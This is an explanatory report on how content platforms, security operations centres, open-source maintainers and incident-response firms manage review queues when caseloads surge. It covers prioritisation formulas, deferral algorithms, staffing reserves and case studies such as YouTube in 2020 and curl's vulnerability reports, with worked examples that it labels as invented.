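Legitimate use often surges at the same time as misuse. When WhatsApp introduced its one-chat limit, people were relying on the service to talk to doctors, teachers and isolated relatives. WhatsApp acknowledged that many forwarded messages were helpful, and that people had used them to organise public support for health workers. A forwarding limit slows those messages too, because the service can't read encrypted messages to tell which are useful.

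In the example with 50,000 accounts, a strict limit would mostly affect requests that no reviewer would have seen. If 1% of requests go to review and the refused requests are typical, the service refuses 100 requests to avoid one review. At a review rate of 10%, it refuses 10. Limits therefore refuse fewer user requests per review avoided when they apply to a risky feature, or to accounts with several recent violations, than when they apply to everything.

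A limit can also penalize people for mistakes. Avasthi (2026) points out that arXiv counts rejected submissions toward the monthly total, so one rejection uses up half of a researcher's allowance. Avasthi's broader objection is that the cap ties the pace of publication to moderators' available time, when researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now produce real results much faster. This is a strong objection to a permanent cap but a weaker one to a temporary cap, because without a cap, careful authors also have to wait in the backlog.

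Abuse reports and appeals need more generous limits than posts or image requests. Someone who sees dozens of copies of an attack video may have good reason to report each one, and refusing those reports would shorten the queue without reducing the harm. Grouping duplicate reports saves reviewers work and burdens users less than refusing them. In security, limits on senders can reduce password guessing and repeated scans, but they do little against something like the React flaw, which attackers could exploit with a single request.

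The company also needs a plan for ending a temporary restriction. If people have saved up requests while a feature was off, turning it back on for everyone at once may start a second burst. The company can restore the feature to a tenth of accounts at a time and pause if the backlog starts growing again.

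## What do content platforms do when the queue outgrows them?

Even with rate limits and on-call staff, a burst can bring more cases than reviewers can decide. The platform must then choose which cases reviewers see first, which ones software decides alone and which ones nobody reviews. These choices can prevent a good deal of harm with the same number of reviewers, but only if the platform adjusts them as the queue grows.

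### Ranking cases by the harm a review prevents

Meta says it decides which posts its reviewers see first mainly by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. Previously, reviewers spent most of their time on user-reported posts, many of them mild or harmless.

Makhijani and colleagues account for how long a review takes, which Meta's list, updated in November 2024, omits. Their measure, review value, compares the bad experiences a review prevents with the effort it takes. A simple version multiplies a severity weight by the chance of a violation and the expected further views, then divides by the review time. The figures below are invented.

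| Case | Severity weight | Chance of violation | Further views | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam post | 1 | 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Possible threat of violence | 50 | 30% | 2,000 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Long video, perhaps graphic | 5 | 50% | 20,000 | 20 | 2,500 |

If the platform didn't divide by review time, the order would be reversed. The video has the highest value per case, but a reviewer could decide 20 spam posts in the 20 minutes it takes. The order also depends heavily on the severity weights. If the platform doubled the weight for threats to 100, the threat would come first. Ofcom describes the underlying choice as one between protecting many users from something fairly mild and protecting fewer users from something worse.

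Because only further views count, a post's priority can fall while it waits. Some cases would then never reach the front of the queue, which is a problem if the platform has promised to decide every case within a day. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula that adds credit for waiting:

priority = chance of escalation + α × waiting credit

If the credit is the number of hours waited divided by 24, and α is 0.5, a case with a 5% chance of escalation ranks above a new case with a 50% chance once it has waited about 22 hours. In the simulation, raising α reduced missed deadlines but lengthened waits for the cases that most needed escalation.

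A platform can also raise the priority of a topic during a crisis. Makhijani and colleagues simulated giving extra weight to posts about civic matters, health and COVID-19. A weight of four achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of widely seen posts on those topics, with a modest loss of coverage elsewhere.

### Strict ranking or guaranteed shares

Facebook also has to decide which queue a reviewer should work on next. Makhijani and colleagues simulated 51 queues in three groups, A, B and C, with most of the valuable cases in A and C. Under strict ranking, reviewers took cases from A first, then B, then C. Under the alternative, 60% of reviewers' requests went to A and C, with A ahead of C, and 40% went to B.

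Strict ranking achieved more review value when capacity was low because nearly all the work went to A, but the shares did better with more capacity because reviewers reached C sooner. As capacity grew, turnaround in A fell under both methods, but much more under strict ranking.

An invented example shows why the better method changes. Suppose A contains 40 hours of work worth 10 points an hour, B 60 hours worth 2, and C 40 hours worth 8.

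| Reviewer hours | Ranking A, B, C | 60:40 shares | Ranking A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 420 | 340 | 480 |
| 100 | 520 | 640 | 760 |
| 140 | 840 | 840 | 840 |

The shares overtake the first ranking at about 67 hours, when they have cleared all of A and start on C. But ranking C above B beats both until there is enough capacity for everything. So the shares partly made up for a ranking that put B too high, and the simulation doesn't show that they are better in general.

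Their advantage is that every queue gets some review. With 50 hours, the ranking A, C, B would leave B unreviewed, and the platform might not notice if B's cases became more serious. Guaranteeing every queue a small share would protect against this while giving up much less than 40%. The platform could also shrink the share during a burst, since Makhijani and colleagues allow the percentages to change with the workload.

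### How volunteers order their work

On Reddit, volunteer moderators choose the order in which they review reports. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 of them, who together moderated more than 400 communities. Of the 106 who used Reddit's moderation queue, 56 worked straight through the list at least some of the time. Some started with the newest reports because those discussions were still active, while others started with the oldest because that seemed fairer.

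Others set priorities. Some put reports from users first, and some began with posts that software had held back, in case the software had made a mistake. A few cleared the easy cases before the difficult ones, which can shorten the average wait but is a poor rule if a difficult case is a credible threat. If a reviewer has ten one-minute cases and one that takes half an hour, the average wait before review is 5 minutes with the easy ones first and 31 minutes with the hard one first.

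One moderator compared the queue to a set of smoke alarms and advised newcomers to look for several going off together. A cluster of reports often leads to a thread that the moderator can lock, which resolves the existing cases and prevents more.

Moderators who work from the same list can end up reviewing the same case. About three-quarters of those surveyed had experienced this, though most of them called it rare or occasional. It was more frequent in large communities with large teams. An earlier paper, *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024), simulated teams clearing 100 reports, with each moderator always choosing one of the top two. Ten moderators needed 208 units of time, compared with 50 if they had not duplicated work. Each started about 60 reports but completed ten.

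When moderators share a queue, adding people during a burst helps much less than their number suggests. In a simulation, going from two moderators to ten cut the time needed by 35%, instead of the 80% expected from five times as many people. Real moderators probably waste less time because they don't all choose from the top two reports, and Reddit shows them when colleagues are active. A platform can largely avoid duplicated work by assigning each case to one person, as Facebook's system does, or by showing moderators the list in different orders.

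### Turning cases away

Ranking can't help every case when arrivals exceed capacity for long. Suppose 1,000 posts an hour need review, the team can decide 500, and a post draws no more views after 24 hours. If reviewers work in order of arrival, a post that arrives t hours into the overload has 500t posts ahead of it and waits t hours. After two days, reviewers see only posts that no longer draw views, so they prevent almost no harm.

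Reviewing half the posts promptly and skipping the rest would be better. Many platforms do something like this with two fixed thresholds. Software removes posts it rates as very likely to be harmful, keeps those that seem safe and sends the rest to reviewers. But with fixed thresholds, reviewers get too many posts in a burst and may be idle in a quiet week.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose an algorithm that takes the length of the queue into account. It divides posts into types that look alike to software and treats harmless posts as having negative harm. For each new post, it follows these steps:

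1. Remove the post if its type is harmful on average, and otherwise keep it. This decision stands until a reviewer changes it.
2. Estimate r, the expected loss per period because this decision may be wrong. Multiply it by ℓ, the number of periods in which the post will draw views.
3. Send the post to review if βrℓ is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β determines how much queueing the platform tolerates.
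4. When choosing what to review next, multiply the number of waiting posts of each type by how quickly reviewers can decide them. Take the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

The third step adjusts the thresholds automatically. As more posts of one type wait, a new post of that type must have a larger expected benefit to join the queue.

In the main experiment, harm was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both types of post, and averaged −1 for the first type and 0.1 for the second. This gives an r of 0.083 for the first type and 0.351 for the second. Reviewers are more useful for the second type because its posts are borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods and the algorithm's standard β of about 0.032, at most two posts of the first type and six of the second can wait for review at once.

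Lykouris and Weng then varied the number of reviewers. Each cycle of 5,000 periods had nine reviewers for the first 4,000 and two for the rest. Nine reviewers could decide up to 75% of arriving posts, and two could decide up to 17%. When capacity fell, the queues filled to their limits and the software's decisions stood for the remaining posts, without anyone having to change a setting.

Regret measures each method's extra loss compared with an idealised plan that has the same capacity but reviews admitted posts without delay. The algorithm's regret stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one given the arrival rates and reviewer numbers but not the current queue length.

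The algorithm also has a mathematical guarantee. If capacity and arrivals vary over windows of w periods, and there are K types with a longest lifetime of ℓ, its average regret is at most roughly proportional to

w√(Kℓ) + K

When lifetimes are long, making them four times longer roughly doubles the worst-case regret, but would quadruple it if the platform relied entirely on software or sent every post to reviewers.

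A lot of harm can get through even when regret is low, because the idealised plan used for comparison can't review every post either. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows each post's lifetime, and that a post does harm at a constant rate throughout its lifetime. The last assumption is doubtful for Facebook posts, which often collect half their engagement within hours. If most of the harm comes early, the queue limits should probably be stricter.

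### Keeping some capacity for unfamiliar cases

The algorithm described so far uses known values for how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice, software has to estimate these values from reviewers' decisions, which give no information about posts the reviewers never see. This matters in a burst of new material, when the estimates are likely to be worst.

Lykouris and Weng show how the learning can fail. In one simulation, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos were harmful, and the videos appeared only after a queue of text posts had formed. Under a standard learning method, there were always more text posts waiting, so reviewers never saw a video in 100,000 periods. The software kept the videos online because it had no evidence that they were harmful.

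One solution reserves a place in the queue for a type of post that software can't yet classify, and reviewers take that post first. With this change, the algorithm soon learned that most videos were harmful. During a burst, a platform could do the same by having people review a few examples of each new kind of material before ranking the rest.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar choice for answers from a language model. Its rule sends an answer to an expert if the expected cost of an error exceeds the full cost of review, including the delay to later cases. For example, if an error costs 10 units and a review costs 1, the expert sees every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If a long queue raises the full cost of review to 4 units, the cut-off falls to 60%.

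The rule also starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so experts see unfamiliar cases until there is enough evidence to trust the model. In tests with medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could decide each case before the next arrived, but greatly reduced the extra cost when they were slower.

### Spring 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic forced platforms to send reviewers home, so review capacity suddenly fell. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube says it chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

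YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Removals more than tripled in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy.

Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reported, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Reinstated videos therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 41,000 to 163,000. The 163,000 were 1.4% of removals, which is a poor guide to the error rate because so few people appealed. If one in ten wrongly removed videos was reinstated on appeal, about 14% of removals were mistakes.

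To limit the damage, YouTube generally didn't issue strikes, its formal penalties, for removals that no person had reviewed, and it assigned more staff to appeals. If each appeal took 15 minutes, the offered load from appeals would have risen from 19 to 37 reviewers, compared with about 1,300 if people had checked all 11.4 million removals at the same speed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the videos were removed before anyone had viewed them.

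Facebook's results depended much more on the type of content. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that Facebook acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter, up from 9.6 million the quarter before, after it expanded its automated detection. But it acted on fewer pieces of suicide and self-injury content, down from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

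The fall in self-injury removals shows how software can depend on reviewers. Facebook's reviewers judged this material and helped improve the technology that found identical and near-identical copies. With fewer reviewers, the software received less input. Their absence can't easily explain the whole decline, though, because removals had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers were at work for most of that quarter.

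Facebook also saved work by not always offering appeals. Users could still say they disagreed, and Facebook looked at many of those complaints. But it lost much of the kind of evidence about mistakes that YouTube got from appeals. It also stopped estimating how often users saw violent content or nudity, so it couldn't tell from its usual measure whether exposure had increased.

Some of the declines reversed in the next quarter. Instagram, which Facebook owned, acted on 1.3 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content, up from 277,400, and 1.0 million pieces of child nudity and sexual exploitation content, up from 481,000. Review capacity was still below normal (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*), so better technology may explain part of the recovery.

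This natural experiment can't isolate the effect of the reviewer shortage, because the amount of harmful content and the technology were changing too. Much of the material was also probably familiar, and software would probably make more mistakes in a burst of new material. Better models are a reason to expect better results today than in 2020, but a platform would still need enough people to handle appeals and check samples.

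### Why language matters

Reviewers can't do much with posts in languages they can't read, so each language needs its own team, and small teams need proportionally more headroom. Suppose a platform has one language with a load of 400 and 25 with a load of 4 each. Under the square-root rule with β = 2, it needs 440 reviewers for the first and eight for each of the others, or 640 in total. If everyone could review every language, it would need 545.

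The difference is greater in a burst. If a local event adds enough work for 16 reviewers, the large team can absorb it, because it then needs 416 reviewers and has 440. The small team can't, because it needs 20 and has eight.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In its first report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 for English, 81 for German, 20 for Spanish and one for Polish. Without the number of cases in each language, these counts don't show how much spare capacity X had. But one person can't be on duty around the clock, so X would probably have had to rely on software or on reviewers using translation to handle a burst in Polish.

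Automated detection has sometimes reached some languages before others. Facebook's gains against hate speech in the first half of 2020 came from improvements in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. A burst of misuse in a language with few reviewers and poor detection could barely show up in the queue. Current language models can translate and classify posts in many languages, which should make it easier for teams to share cases. Platforms still need people who understand local slang and politics to check the results.

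### Crisis rules and protocols

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. On the recommendation of a board of national regulators, the European Commission can require very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures and report on them. The platform chooses the measures, which can include more resources for moderation. The requirement can last up to three months and can be extended by up to three more.

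This procedure is far too slow for a burst that lasts a few hours. It also doesn't require a platform to prove in advance that it can handle a given number of cases. Under Article 48, the Commission is supposed to encourage platforms to help write, test and apply voluntary crisis protocols. Those tests could cover review capacity, but the article sets no minimum for it.

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that services have protocols for sudden increases in illegal content during a crisis. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs an incident protocol for attacks whose perpetrators or accomplices spread footage online. Its members share digital fingerprints of the footage, so once one company's reviewers identify a new version, the others can block copies automatically. Sharing fingerprints this way would have saved much duplicated work after Christchurch, but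 it helps little with comments, threats or other material that software can't match to a known file.

A protocol can establish who is in charge and whom to call, but a platform would have to run a drill to find out whether its team has enough capacity. It could add several hundred hours of past cases to a test queue at short notice, then measure how many reviewers start work, how long urgent cases wait and how many decisions are wrong. It should repeat the drill at night and in a less widely spoken language.

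### Passing the surge to hotlines and police

Some cases need action from a child-protection hotline or the police. If the platform speeds up its own decisions, these organisations may receive a larger burst of referrals.

A platform can meet its own target by moving its queue to the hotline that receives its referrals. Suppose 1% of all cases need a referral and the hotline can handle 12 referrals an hour. During the four-hour burst of 4,500 cases an hour, human reviewers who decide 1,000 cases an hour make 10 referrals an hour, so the hotline keeps up. If software decides every case immediately, the hotline receives 45 referrals an hour and has a backlog of 132 when the burst ends. It then receives nine an hour and needs 44 hours to catch up. The platform can reduce the problem by grouping duplicates, marking urgent cases and including the evidence an investigator will need.

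The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the country's hotline for online child exploitation, received about 485,000 reports connected with AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. OpenAI sent it about 75,000 reports in the same period, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Such counts can rise because companies detect more or have more users, and a report may concern an uploaded image rather than an AI-generated one. But someone still has to sort the reports and decide which need an investigation.

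AI companies disclose less about the queues in which these cases begin. OpenAI has outlined how its staff review flagged activity. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 averaged about 2,600 an hour. Spending 15 minutes on each would have kept more than 650 reviewers busy day and night, so software probably made most of the decisions. Readers can't tell from the numbers of bans and appeals how many flagged accounts a person read, or how long the most serious ones waited.

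## How do security operations centres cope with floods of alerts?

Security operations centres (SOCs) mostly cope by taking analysts off other work, and they call in extra people if that isn't enough. This works well for a short burst, but much less well for a lasting rise in alerts or against an attacker who strikes when few people are in reserve.

### A reserve made of analysts' other work

Shah, Ganesan and colleagues modelled such a reserve in *Dynamic Optimization of the Level of Operational Effectiveness of a CSOC* (2018), with help from managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. Shah, Sinha and colleagues then tested the model against a simulated attacker in *Two Can Play That Game* (2018). In the model, alerts arrive as a Poisson process averaging 1,919 an hour, and analysts can inspect 1,920 an hour. Each inspection takes about 15 seconds, just long enough to judge an alert's severity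 and whether it needs a full investigation.

Utilisation is therefore 99.95%, but the capacity of 1,920 alerts an hour counts only 80% of the analysts' time. They spend the other 20% on reports, training and new detection rules. If they dropped that work, they could inspect 2,400 alerts an hour, or 25% more. Centres usually plan this way because a larger gap between arrivals and ordinary capacity would leave analysts idle.

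Even without a burst, the backlog averages 1,175 alerts. Kingman's approximation gives about 960, so ordinary chance variation explains most of it. (The researchers equate 1,175 alerts with an average turnaround of one hour, although Little's law gives 37 minutes.)

Analysts can normally process only one more alert an hour than arrives, so 1,000 extra alerts would take about six weeks to clear. If analysts spent all their time on alerts, clearing them would take about two hours. Managers at the laboratory said they would first move analysts from other work to alerts, then help with the alerts themselves, and then bring in on-call analysts.

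Reports and training can wait a few days with little harm, but a detection rule that nobody improves keeps producing false alarms. So a centre that borrows the 20% for months will probably add to its own workload.

### When to spend the reserve

In the model, the centre has a reserve of extra inspections for each two-week period, equal to less than 5% of the normal number of alerts. If it uses them up too early, it has none left for a later burst.

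Shah, Ganesan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in simulation and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Each hour, the program receives the backlog, the reserve left and the hours left in the period, then chooses how many extra inspections to draw from the reserve. A backlog of up to 1,175 alerts carries no penalty. Above that, the penalty rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at 4,350 alerts, which the centre treats as its four-hour limit, so a backlog of 2,000 carries a penalty of 0.26. During training, the score also included a bonus for keeping some of the reserve.

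The simulated attacker knew the backlog and the remaining reserve, and could choose when to add alerts. As long as it added no more alerts than the reserve could cover, average turnaround stayed below two hours nearly all the time and never reached the four-hour limit. When it added 10% more than the reserve could cover, turnaround exceeded the limit in about a fifth of all hours. The learned policy was good at timing but couldn't make up for too small a reserve.

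Shah and colleagues also found that the policy sometimes reacted too strongly to small rises and ran out of reserve before the period ended. After retraining, it waited longer before using its reserve, which raised the average backlog but kept turnaround below two hours about 95% of the time.

Researchers compared a learned policy with a rule that a duty manager could apply by hand. Whenever the backlog exceeds a threshold, the manager uses just enough extra inspections from a reserve to bring it back to the threshold. If ordinary alerts alone never push the backlog past the threshold, this rule can't use more extra inspections than there are extra alerts, so the reserve lasts if it is at least as large as the surge. The rule allowed longer backlogs than the learned policy. A more aggressive version, which cut the backlog to its normal level each time, ran out of reserve in one test. A manager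 without a trained model should probably use the first version.

### Estimating capacity from old tickets

The Army model starts from a known capacity, but many organisations don't know theirs. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimated it from the times at which a large logistics company opened and resolved security tickets. Their method has four steps:

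1. Reconstruct the number of open tickets over time, and calculate the share of time spent at each backlog size.
2. Fit a mixture of bell curves to these shares. Several peaks suggest that conditions changed.
3. Divide the record into periods with fairly steady conditions.
4. For each period, simulate a queue with different numbers of staff and different total throughputs, and keep the pair whose simulated backlogs best match the real ones.

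The simulation reuses the recorded resolution times and gaps between tickets. It needs no staffing data, so the company's staffing records can serve as a check.

| Period | Staff, recorded | Staff, estimated | Jobs a day, recorded | Jobs a day, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–October 2019 | 120 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| October 2019–April 2020 | 106 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| April 2020–early 2025 | 103 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

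The paper reports that about 110 defenders were active throughout, while throughput fell from roughly 33 to 14 jobs a day. It says these estimates are 91–96% accurate. That is fair for the number of staff, where the largest error is 8%, but the throughput estimate for the middle period is 39% too high.

When a queue stays about the same length, a team closes tickets about as fast as they arrive, so throughput measures demand. The fall in throughput therefore doesn't show that the defenders became less capable. The usual number of open tickets also fell, from about 200 to about 100. By Little's law, turnaround hardly changed, going from about six days to about seven. To learn what a team can do in a burst, a planner should look at weeks when plenty of tickets were waiting.

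The method is harder to judge for open-source software, where Etcibasi and colleagues had no staffing records to check it against. They applied it to more than 4,000 flaws reported between 2017 and 2024 and describe the number of people fixing them as stable, at 221 to 250. In the conference version of their paper, the values for eight of the ten periods fall within that range, but the other two are 35 and 109.

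The logistics company's backlog rose again in 2025, towards 500 tickets, after it introduced more sensitive detection software. The researchers left this rise out of the fit, although it would have been a useful test of the method on a growing backlog.

### AI-assisted vulnerability reports

People who maintain software face a similar queue when researchers report security flaws. One example is curl, a free data transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. In October 2025, its maintainers finished checking 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, and about 15% were real, according to a weekly email from its lead developer (Stenberg, 2025).

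At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports because so many were worthless. The number of reports fell substantially, then rose again, and their quality improved. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In May, curl received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures from Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026).

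Better reports don't reduce the work much. A maintainer can close an obviously false report quickly, but has to reproduce a credible one, judge its severity and perhaps write a fix. If each credible report takes four hours (an invented figure), one a day takes 28 hours a week.

Some reports also arrive in batches. On November 5, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic, which the project had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He entered them into the public tracker over several days to soften the impact.

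Bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report security flaws, also received more reports. Submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions that month, up 76% in a year, and that about a quarter were valid.

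The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores to published flaws. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in early 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before, according to NIST (2026). The growth from 2020 to 2025 averaged about 29% a year, and much of it came before AI-written reports were common.

### Burst or lasting rise?

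These figures fit a lasting rise with bursts on top. Bugcrowd's quadrupling was sudden enough to be a burst, but curl's high rate lasted from spring into autumn, and NIST's submissions have grown for years. HackerOne's yearly comparison is weaker evidence because March may have been an unusual month across the industry.

The strongest reason to expect a fall in reports is that old software contains a limited number of old bugs. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, made this argument in a comment on Stenberg's April post. Some of the reported bugs were more than ten years old, so he expected fewer reports once developers had fixed them. Stenberg thought a plateau within a few years was possible, but pointed out that developers keep adding new bugs. In October he expected no decrease for several months. Even if the HAProxy developer is right, a team can treat a rise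 that lasts a year or more as permanent when it plans staffing, because it has time to hire and train people.

A reserve for bursts can't absorb such a rise for long. If an SOC's alerts grew by 29% a year, as NIST's submissions did, they would use up the 20% of extra capacity in the analysts' other work in less than a year, leaving none for the next burst.

Pausing intake suits a burst better than a lasting rise. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its maintainers came back rested, as Stenberg describes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). But in early September he wrote of an "extensive queue" of reports, and by early October the project had 22 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in open-source software, also paused submissions. HackerOne explained that the balance between finding flaws and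 being able to fix them had changed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

When a rise in volume lasts, teams need to permanently change what people review. NIST added details to its records of nearly 42,000 security flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, it has given priority to flaws that meet set criteria and taken most of its old backlog off the schedule. If organisations keep publishing flaws at the rate of the first eight months of 2026, the year's total would be about 87,000, and repeating the 2025 record would cover only about half of them.

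Curl made a similar change on October 26, when it began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions fall below high severity, so the private team now handles far fewer cases alone. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. However, attackers can read about these flaws before users have the fix.

Rewards also affect the number of reports. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Curl, which no longer pays, had seen almost no such reports since spring. Two cases don't prove that payment explains the difference. Still, removing payment is easy to try when most reports are worthless,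 though it does little about accurate ones.

### When attackers choose the moment

In a model with Poisson arrivals, cases arrive at random times, so if the wait exceeds an hour 5% of the time, 5% of cases arrive during those periods. An attacker who deliberately targets long waits can encounter them far more often, even if the centre's average wait never changes.

Bursts of alerts can take longer to clear at night and on holidays, when fewer analysts are working. In August 2021, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that they had seen more high-impact ransomware attacks on holidays and weekends, when offices are normally closed. Suppose the Army centre has a third of its usual alerts and a third of its usual analysts at night. Utilisation is the same as by day, but by putting off other work the analysts can do only 160 extra inspections an hour instead of 480. Clearing 1,000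 extra alerts takes over six hours instead of about two.

Planners should therefore set the night reserve by the size of the surge it must handle, not as a percentage of night traffic. In this example, two on-call analysts who can start immediately would add 480 inspections an hour and cut the recovery time to under two hours.

The alert rate can also rise because an attack is under way, so the queue is longest when delay is most dangerous. Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues model this in *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints*. In their model, analysts cannot see the true level of threat, and they can inspect an alert quickly, investigate it deeply or wait for more evidence. The method penalises very long backlogs more heavily than an average would, and limits both deep investigations and missed attacks. In simulations based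 on two public datasets, the centre was close to full load 12–14% of the time, and its backlog was then 34–41% longer. The datasets record network traffic, not analysts at work, so the percentages may not apply to a real centre.

Attackers may also trigger alerts on purpose to distract analysts. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, studied how a centre could protect analysts' attention from such attacks. In their model, new alerts interrupt an analyst who is still inspecting an earlier one, so showing every alert at once can prevent analysts from finishing any of them. Their software learns which categories of alert to make less noticeable for a while. In simulations this reduced the risk by up to 20%, which is useful, but a centre would still need enough analysts.

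### Grouping, protected capacity and random checks

Grouping related alerts usually saves the most work. At 15 seconds each, 1,000 alerts with the same cause take more than four hours to inspect separately, while one analyst might assess them as a group in ten minutes. But a group can hide the one alert that matters. Software should open a separate case when an alert involves a new machine, a new account or a higher severity, and analysts should check a few alerts from each group before closing it.

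Ranking the remaining cases helps analysts start with the most serious. The systems that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed rank cases by factors such as the importance of the affected machine, unusual behaviour by the user and matches with known attacks. Without ranking, analysts may disagree widely about what to escalate. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts reviewed the same unranked alerts and escalated 17%, 24% and 62% of them, so the second tier's load would depend heavily on who was on duty. Two analysts who received a well-ranked set made no false escalations, but a study with four analysts is too small to show how large the benefit is.

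A centre can also reserve some analysts for severe alerts. Suppose 20 severe alerts arrive an hour and each takes 15 minutes to investigate. The load is 5, and the square-root rule with β = 2 gives ten analysts. They would spend half their time on alerts and could use the rest to write reports and detection rules. The Army centre gives up this same work in a surge, but with reserved analysts, a flood of minor alerts can't use up the time set aside for severe ones.

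If several clients share the centre, each also needs a guaranteed minimum amount of review. Otherwise, a flood of severe alerts from one client could leave the others with none.

If a centre uses fixed priorities, an attacker who knows which alerts it ignores can try to trigger only those. Suppose two categories each produce 1,000 alerts an hour, and analysts can inspect only 1,000 of the 2,000. An undetected attack does 10 units of harm if its alert falls in category A and 4 if it falls in B. If analysts always inspect A, the attacker chooses B and does 4 units of harm. Checking alerts at random reduces the attacker's advantage.

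Now suppose they inspect a random share p of A and 1 − p of B. The expected harm is 10(1 − p) through A and 4p through B. These are equal when p = 10/14, or about 71%, and the attacker can then expect to do only 2.9 units of harm through either category. The same number of inspections prevents more harm because the attacker can't count on either category going uninspected.

The example assumes that inspection always reveals an attack and that each attack causes one alert. If an attack causes several alerts, checking even a small share of all alerts can reveal it. For example, if analysts inspect a random 5% of low-priority alerts and an attack causes 20 of them, the chance that they see at least one is 64%.

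### When many clients need incident response

After a serious break-in, many organisations call a specialist incident-response firm to remove the intruder and restore their systems, and a cyber insurer may pay for it. A shared trigger can make many of a firm's clients need help at once, as also happens with contractors who review content or alerts.

Suppose a firm has ten teams, and each client needs one for five days.

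| Clients hit at once | Average wait | Longest wait | Total waiting, in client-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 days | 0 days | 0 |
| 20 | 2.5 days | 5 days | 50 |
| 50 | 10 days | 20 days | 500 |
| 100 | 22.5 days | 45 days | 2,250 |

Once all the teams are busy, total waiting grows much faster than the number of clients. An insurer that estimates losses from separate incidents could therefore underestimate the losses when many happen at once. If a break-in costs $500,000 plus $50,000 for each day the client waits, 100 break-ins cost $50 million when they are spread over several years and no client has to wait, but $162.5 million when they all happen at once.

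Large events may not be rare enough to ignore. In the insurance claims that Henderson and colleagues analysed, events with ten times as many victims were only five to seven times rarer. If the same holds for this firm's clients, and an event that hits at least ten of them happens once a year, one that hits at least 100 would happen every five to seven years.

The outcome can change more abruptly if the attack spreads from client to client. Suppose each affected client infects another every ten days on average until a team has finished with it. The ten teams can finish two clients a day. With 15 affected clients, 1.5 new cases appear a day and the number falls. With 25, there are 2.5 new cases a day, and the number grows although every team is working at full speed. The turning point is 20 clients, the number of clients the teams finish a day divided by the daily infections per client. Doubling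 the number of teams would raise it to 40. (The model leaves out clients who protect themselves in the meantime, so the growth would not continue forever.)

Cases with a common cause do have the advantage of being similar. If the first few teams write instructions that shorten later jobs from five days to two, the average wait for 100 clients falls from 22.5 days to about 12. Clients can also do some of the steps themselves, and the firm can first visit the clients whose losses are growing fastest.

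Like any client of a shared contractor, an insurer should ask its response firms about their other commitments. It can also record which of its clients depend on the same software and warn them when a serious flaw appears in it. In the example with 100 clients and five-day jobs, preventing ten of the break-ins would save 450 client-days of waiting, twice as much as adding an eleventh team.
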